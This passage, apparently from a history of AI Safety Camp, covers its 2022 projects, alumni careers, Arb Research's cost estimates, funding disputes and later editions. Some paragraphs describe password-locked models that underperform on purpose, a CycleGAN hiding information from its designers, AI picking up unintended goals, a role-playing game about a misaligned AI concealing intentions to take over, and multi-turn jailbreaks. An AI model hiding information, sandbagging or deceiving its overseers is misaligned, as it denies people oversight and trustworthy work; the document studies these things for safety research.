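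In the data, the number of alignment papers on arXiv seemed to drop sharply after 2019, while the number of forum posts kept increasing. The team suspected a gap in its collection, which it had built on a bibliography from 2020, and trained a classifier to find the missing papers. The classifier learned to tell the 707 alignment papers from papers they cited that were not about alignment. On the fifth of the papers held back for testing, it reached an AUC of 0.75, which means that it gives a random alignment paper a higher score than a random paper of the other kind three times out of four.

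The classifier also rejected papers on quantum physics, which is an easier task. The team then applied it to arXiv's whole AI section and added the 4,621 papers that scored above 75%. With these, the drop disappeared and arXiv papers increased as fast as forum posts. The gap in the bibliography makes this believable, but the size of the correction is uncertain. The classifier added more than six times as many papers as people had selected, and with an AUC of 0.75, a good number of them may not be about alignment. General AI research was also growing quickly, so false positives would have increased over time too.

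The team built prototypes with the dataset. One was an interactive map of the literature. Another summarised articles with GPT-J, an open language model of six billion parameters that the team had trained further on the collected texts. A third was a search engine that found posts similar to a given one and used an OpenAI model to explain how they differed.

By 2026, models were also doing part of the experimental work. In one alignment experiment, Anthropic (2026) built nearly 700 models with known habits, such as answering maths questions correctly only when given a password. Another model wrote the training data for most types of habit.

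### Goals that nobody intended

Harriet Farlow, Nate Rush and Claudio Ceruti, with Daniel Kokotajlo as mentor, looked at how an AI might pick up goals from ideas. Memetics treats ideas and habits as "memes", which spread from mind to mind by imitation much as genes spread by reproduction. Alignment researchers already distinguish the base objective, which training rewards, from the mesa-objective, which the trained system comes to pursue. A robot rewarded for reaching a green exit, for example, might learn to seek out anything green. In three posts called *Machines vs Memes*, Farlow, Rush and Ceruti (2022) asked whether there could be a third kind of objective, which comes from the memes a system absorbs. If so, an AI trained to have the right goal might still acquire a different one later from people or other AIs.

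The idea goes back to a question by Kokotajlo (2020), *What if memes are common in highly capable minds?* In the view Kokotajlo described, the ideas in a person's head explain their behaviour better than genes or nutrition do, just as the sailors on a ship explain its course better than its size or layout does. Kokotajlo thought that if AI minds worked the same way, the gap between the goals engineers intend and the goals systems pursue would be a severe problem.

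Daniel Filan raised the strongest objection in a comment on that earlier post. Memes mutate, reproduce and compete, so they need a population to spread in, and anyone applying the theory to an AI has to say what that population is. A single isolated system might have none. The objection is weaker for a model trained on human writing, which contains many competing ideas, and for systems that exchange messages. It is also unclear whether a third kind of objective is needed. If an idea changes what a system pursues, the system's mesa-objective has changed, and memetics would describe how this happened without adding a new kind of goal. The team wrote that they were not experts in AI safety and asked for corrections.

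Jan Czechowski's personal post discussed unintended behaviour that researchers had already observed in a neural network. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu and Zhmoginov, 2017) studied a network that learned to turn aerial photographs into street maps and then back into the original photographs. A street map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so an ordinary one does not contain enough information to rebuild the photograph. The network met both demands by hiding the missing details in the map as a faint pattern that looked like noise. Czechowski considered this a very simple model of misalignment, because the designers had set a task that was impossible without cheating. The post suggested looking for the same behaviour in other training tasks, and for general ways to change a task so that training does not encourage the network to hide information.

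The game team made *The Treacherous Turn*, a tabletop role-playing game set in the modern world, in which the players together control one misaligned AI that hides its intentions. The title is a term for the moment when an AI that has behaved well while it was weak becomes strong enough to act against people. The players discuss what the AI should do, make plans and try to carry them out. A game master controls the humans who stand in their way and describes what happens.

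An introductory scenario, *A Game Called Reality*, teaches the rules and some basic ideas from AI safety. *AI takeover tabletop RPG The Treacherous Turn*, a call for playtesters, describes the scenario's main character as a game-playing AI in a nursing home. The AI has noticed what looks like a huge game world outside and tries to get into it. It bears the residents no ill will, but it treats the real world as another game to win. This gives players an example of an AI that is dangerous because of what it was trained to do.

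*The Treacherous Turn is finished!* (Kokotajlo, 2023) announced the release on 22 May 2023 and recommended the game as an enjoyable way to "red team" AI safety, or look for weaknesses by thinking like the opponent. Kokotajlo's post first proposing such a game, *Two AI risk related game design ideas*, also mentioned "silly fantasies" of it becoming hugely successful and making people more aware of AI risk. The rulebook and the scenario are free to download, and the game's website dates their latest versions to August 2023. There is no known count of how many groups have played it, or test of whether it improves players' understanding of AI risk.

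## After June 2022: careers, verdicts and later camps

The modularity project has the longest known history of the projects that began at the 2022 camp. Bushnaq wrote on Manifund that it continued for two more years, first with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and then at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Bushnaq remembered the first grant as $125,000, more than the fund had given the whole camp in 2021. Bushnaq also thought that, without the camp, getting a job in AI safety would probably have taken at least a year longer and might never have happened.

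After the camp, Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo, a new venture that did not continue the camp project. That project, surveys on moral disagreement, went on until 2023. Hobbhahn wrote that the camp influenced the decision to go deeper into AI safety, but that MATS had a larger effect. MATS is a full-time, in-person programme in which newcomers work under established researchers.

Apollo also employed other alumni. In early 2024 the organisers counted two founders and four employees who had attended some edition of the camp, according to Arb Research. This may be partly because people who meet at a camp later hire one another. In that case, the camp would mainly have affected who works with whom, and to a lesser extent how many people do safety research.

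Karl von Wendt, the novelist on the game team, came back in 2023 to lead a team that wrote stories about how people might lose control of an AI. The team published three pieces, which, like the game, used fiction to explain the risk. Near the end of the 2022 camp, von Wendt reported feeling less knowledgeable about alignment than at the start, and took this as a sign of having learned a lot. Von Wendt had also asked a German institute for technology assessment whether it was working on alignment, and concluded that it did not know there was a problem. Von Wendt recommended that the organisers include unusual topics again.

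Other careers are harder to connect to the 2022 camp. One alumnus, commenting on Arb's study, described leaving a job, spending four months on a camp project and then attending two rounds of MATS. By January 2024 this person had done independent research for about a year. The dates fit the 2022 camp, but the alumnus did not say which edition it was. Arb also named Fabien Roger, then at Redwood Research, and Alex Mallen, then at EleutherAI, as people whose careers plausibly changed direction after the fourth, fifth or sixth camp, but did not specify which camp either attended.

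### What mentors and participants thought

In May 2022, Remmelt Ellen described the teams' progress as mixed. About three mentors were a little negative about the experience, and three others were somewhat to very positive. If the camp had thirteen or fourteen teams, this feedback covers fewer than half of them. The organisers had designed the format around the mentors, but Ellen expected only about two participants to keep working with theirs. Hobbhahn and Eric Landgrebe did, and published their third survey with Beth Barnes in 2023.

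Charlie Steiner's assessment appeared at the same time, but its figures cover only earlier editions because Steiner had interviewed nobody from 2022. Steiner's impression after the interviews was that 35% of the camp's value came from letting people test whether alignment research suited them, 30% from signalling (giving them something to show employers and funders) and 15% from the research itself. Before the interviews, Steiner's guess would have been 35% signalling, 25% research and 15% learning.

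The participants Steiner met had chosen projects that excited them, but they knew the time was short and mostly wanted to produce something they could be proud of. Some learned that alignment research was not for them, which Steiner counted as a success. Steiner also argued that a short, fixed schedule suits engineering better than conceptual work, because nobody can predict how long conceptual work will take. This fits the experience of the 2022 modularity team, which finished the camp with more theories than experiments.

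Steiner guessed that 10–20% of those interested had the time and motivation to apply, and so estimated that more than 2,000 people might benefit from such a programme. With the 229 applications from 2022, the same guess gives about 1,150 to 2,300 people, many times the number the camp could take.

Ellen agreed with Steiner's weights for the first five camps, but thought they left out the contacts people made, which had mattered a lot for some careers and were hard to separate from the other benefits. Ellen also worried about rare outcomes, such as a neglected idea changing the direction of the field, or someone getting hurt at a party that the organisers failed to supervise.

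They differed mainly on the purpose of the research. Ellen valued it both for its results and as a way to learn, because people make real progress towards contributing to the field by seriously attempting a problem together. On this view, a project can be valuable to its team even if nobody else uses the result. That also makes the camp harder to judge, because weak output is no longer clear evidence against it.

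### Arb Research's estimate

In January 2024 Arb Research tried to measure how many new researchers the camp produced. The organisers paid for the study and could comment on it before publication. Arb's two directors were alumni, but they gave the main work to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp.

Holton and Misha Yagudin looked up the publications of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. They found that 21 had first published on AI after their camp, not counting the camp project or work that continued it. Eight of the 21, or 7.9% of the 101, had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields. Holton and Yagudin also surveyed alumni of all editions. Of 24 respondents, four said the camp had been pivotal in starting them on alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of the alumni who didn't respond, the rate would be 1.6% of all 249.

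Holton settled on 5–10%, with 70% confidence. The cost per new researcher then depends on how much a camp of 100 people costs:

| Cost of the camp | If 10% become researchers | If 5% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The organisers publicised the two middle results as a range of $12,000 to $30,000. The full range is much wider, and using the survey's figure of 1.6%, the cost would be about $37,000 to $187,000. The cost per participant, regardless of outcome, is $600 to $3,000. For comparison, Arb calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund paid about $53,000 for one person to spend a year learning to do safety research.

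In the comments, the evaluators also estimated how much research this money would buy. At $30,000 per researcher and ten years of work each, $1 million buys 333 years of research. A discount of 20% a year reduces each researcher's ten years to about 4.5, and if only half of the new researchers become scientists, the total falls to about 75 years. A three-year delay before they start would halve it again.

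The larger uncertainty is whether these people would have entered the field anyway. Holton expected nearly everyone to have been on that path already and was surprised to find several clear changes of direction. But the study followed only people who attended. The applicants the organisers turned down, probably more than 180 in 2022, could have been a comparison group, and some of them must also have become safety researchers.

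The study covers the 2022 camp but gives no separate result for it. Participants from that year had about a year and a half to publish before the study appeared, while those from the fourth camp had more than three years. The rule about follow-up work may also exclude people like Bushnaq, whose later research came directly from a camp project. Both problems would make the 2022 camp look less productive than it was.

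The survey somewhat supports Steiner's view that signalling mattered. Of 20 respondents, 14 had listed their camp work on later applications, and two of them thought it had been crucial in getting grants or jobs.

### The dispute over funding

By then the camp was close to shutting down. After the organisers froze the money from FTX, they could no longer pay themselves, and their operations coordinator left. Linda Linsefors and Ellen ran the 2024 edition as volunteers. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, they asked for donations to reach $28,000, which might pay for a minimal camp the following year. Bushnaq had already given €5,000.

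One commenter thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason to refuse. The commenter pointed out that only two of the papers the organisers listed dated from 2022 or later, one in a "second-tier" journal and one at a NeurIPS workshop. These were evidently the article on soft maximin, which came out of a project at the fifth camp, and the first paper on reflection mechanisms. The list left out at least one other workshop paper from the 2022 camp, Nikiforos Pittaras's paper on betrayal.

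The fifth camp, where teams usually chose their own topics, led to a paper on agents that learn the wrong goal, which appeared at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. No project from the 2022 camp seems to have reached a conference of that rank, even though established researchers had proposed the problems.

Ellen answered that the camp did not aim at selective venues and that critics should count forum posts too. By that measure, the 2022 camp did about as well as the fifth camp before it. The organisers credit the 2022 camp with 17 outputs, all but one of them posts, and the fifth with eight. That is roughly one output for every three participants at each camp, if about 46 people attended in 2022. The count is crude because it gives the memetics team's three-part series three times the weight of a conference paper.

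Linsefors replied that most of the camp's value came from what people learned, so alumni's later research was a better measure than the camp projects. Hobbhahn, for example, had published a good deal since the camp. The commenter had also argued that a few people produce most of the valuable research, so counting new researchers is misleading. Linsefors agreed that this mattered and said the camp had some very successful alumni, but was less sure how successful they would have been without it, a question Arb's study also left open.

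The two sides also disagreed about whether the field still needed the camp. The commenter thought that MATS now attracted better applicants. Linsefors accepted that the camp's participants were less skilled on average, but argued that MATS inevitably turned away some people worth training and that others could not take months off for a full-time programme. Some camp alumni later got into MATS. In the same debate, Hobbhahn wrote that the 2022 projects were probably weaker than those at MATS, but that the camp cost about a fiftieth as much. His estimate is roughly consistent with the camp's cost of $600 to $3,000 per participant and an organiser's guess that MATS spent about $50,000 per person.

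Oliver Habryka had considered the 2023 camp for the Long-Term Future Fund and recommended against a grant. He judged the proposed research leads directly and was excited by only a few. As a group, they seemed markedly worse to him than in past years, so he considered Arb's results for earlier camps a poor guide to later ones. He was still satisfied with the fund's earlier grants to the camp. Bushnaq looked briefly at the 2024 projects and thought they were no worse on average than those of 2022, which was a surprise to Bushnaq because they lacked established mentors. Neither of them compared the camps systematically.

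The appeal succeeded. In April 2024, Linsefors, in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, announced that the camp would continue.

### Later editions

The organisers used the 2022 arrangement, in which each problem had an outside mentor, only once. For the autumn of 2022 they planned a small in-person camp where experienced alumni would invite independent researchers to explore neglected questions. They then introduced research leads for the 2023 online edition. Each team also had a coordinator, who arranged meetings and checked on progress. Everyone was to work at least ten hours a week.

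Replacing mentors with research leads removed the main limit on the camp's size. Established researchers are scarce, but many less experienced people were willing to spend more time on a project in return for help with it. Linsefors argued that the leads' daily involvement largely made up for their inexperience. Leads of research projects still needed some research experience, which could come from an earlier camp.

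| Camp | Who proposed the problems | Projects | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Outside mentors | At least 7 | 229 |
| 2023 | Research leads | 14 | 219 |
| 2024 | Research leads | 26 | About 245 |
| 2025 | Project leads | 32 | 405 |
| 2026 | Project leads | 27 | – |

The 2024 camp had 130 participants. The next year, AI Safety Camp received 405 applications, up 65%, which implies about 245 for 2024, somewhat more than the 222 in the organisers' 2023 appeal. The organisers began to plan for 40 projects in 2026, but Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)* lists only 27 for that edition, which ran online from January to April.

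The subjects also came to include campaigning and law. By 2025, one team was handing out flyers in San Francisco several days a week and another was designing a course on legal liability for AI, as AI Safety Camp (2025) reported. Technical work continued, and one team found that attempts to talk a language model into breaking its rules worked better over several messages than in one. Some teams had also become much larger. One team of 23 listed members studied how language-model-style networks process numerical data. For 2026, AI Safety Camp offered projects on a treaty to pause AI development, short videos about losing control of AI, and detecting dangerous behaviour inside models.

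In early 2026, a twelfth edition was still only proposed and seeking funding. It would fall in 2027 if the camp kept to its usual calendar. Ellen asked for at least $20,000 in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* and had raised nothing by late January, with six weeks left. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations until the end of March. The camp planned to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously when choosing projects, and to develop more work on slowing down AI.
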